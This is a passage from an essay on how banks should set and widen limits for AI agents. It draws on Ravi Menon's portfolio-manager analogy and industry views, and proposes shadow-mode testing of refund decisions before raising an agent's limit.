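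Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, compares AI agents to portfolio managers. A wealthy family doesn't approve every trade its portfolio manager makes, but it does set boundaries. Menon asks why anyone would give an AI agent "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager" (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*).

The comparison supports some delegation, since Menon accepts that nobody should have to approve each trade. It also gives firms a starting point, because most already have written limits for their human managers. If anything, an agent's limits should be tighter at first. An agent has no career to lose, and it can make thousands of trades a day, while a portfolio manager makes perhaps dozens. A firm may also run many copies of the same agent, which would all share any fault.

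Others worry more about moving too slowly. The trade body UK Finance (2025) argues that regulators should not add rules for agents prematurely, and should intervene only at specific points of real uncertainty so that useful products aren't delayed. The consultancy Baringa says criminals already use highly autonomous AI while most firms' defences have little autonomy. Both have commercial reasons for their views, but Baringa's point about fraud is serious. If an attack takes seconds, a bank that waits for an employee to approve each defensive step will lose money that a faster system could have saved.

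That argument is strongest for defensive actions a bank can reverse, such as holding a suspicious payment for an hour, and much weaker for closing an account or refusing a refund. The Mills Review identifies large potential benefits from delegation, including better returns on the £300 billion that British savers keep in low-interest accounts, but expresses doubt that full autonomy would suit either the current rules or the British public.

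A bank can widen an agent's limits as evidence accumulates, much as it would for a new employee. In the dispute example, people decide 160 refunds above £500 every day. The agent can record what it would have done in each case, without showing the reviewer. After 19 days the bank has about 3,000 comparisons. If the agent made no mistakes, its true error rate is probably below 0.1%, and the bank could reasonably raise the limit to £1,000. If it made 60, the limit should stay at £500. When the vendor replaces the underlying model, the agent should go back to the £500 limit until the new version has been through the same comparison.
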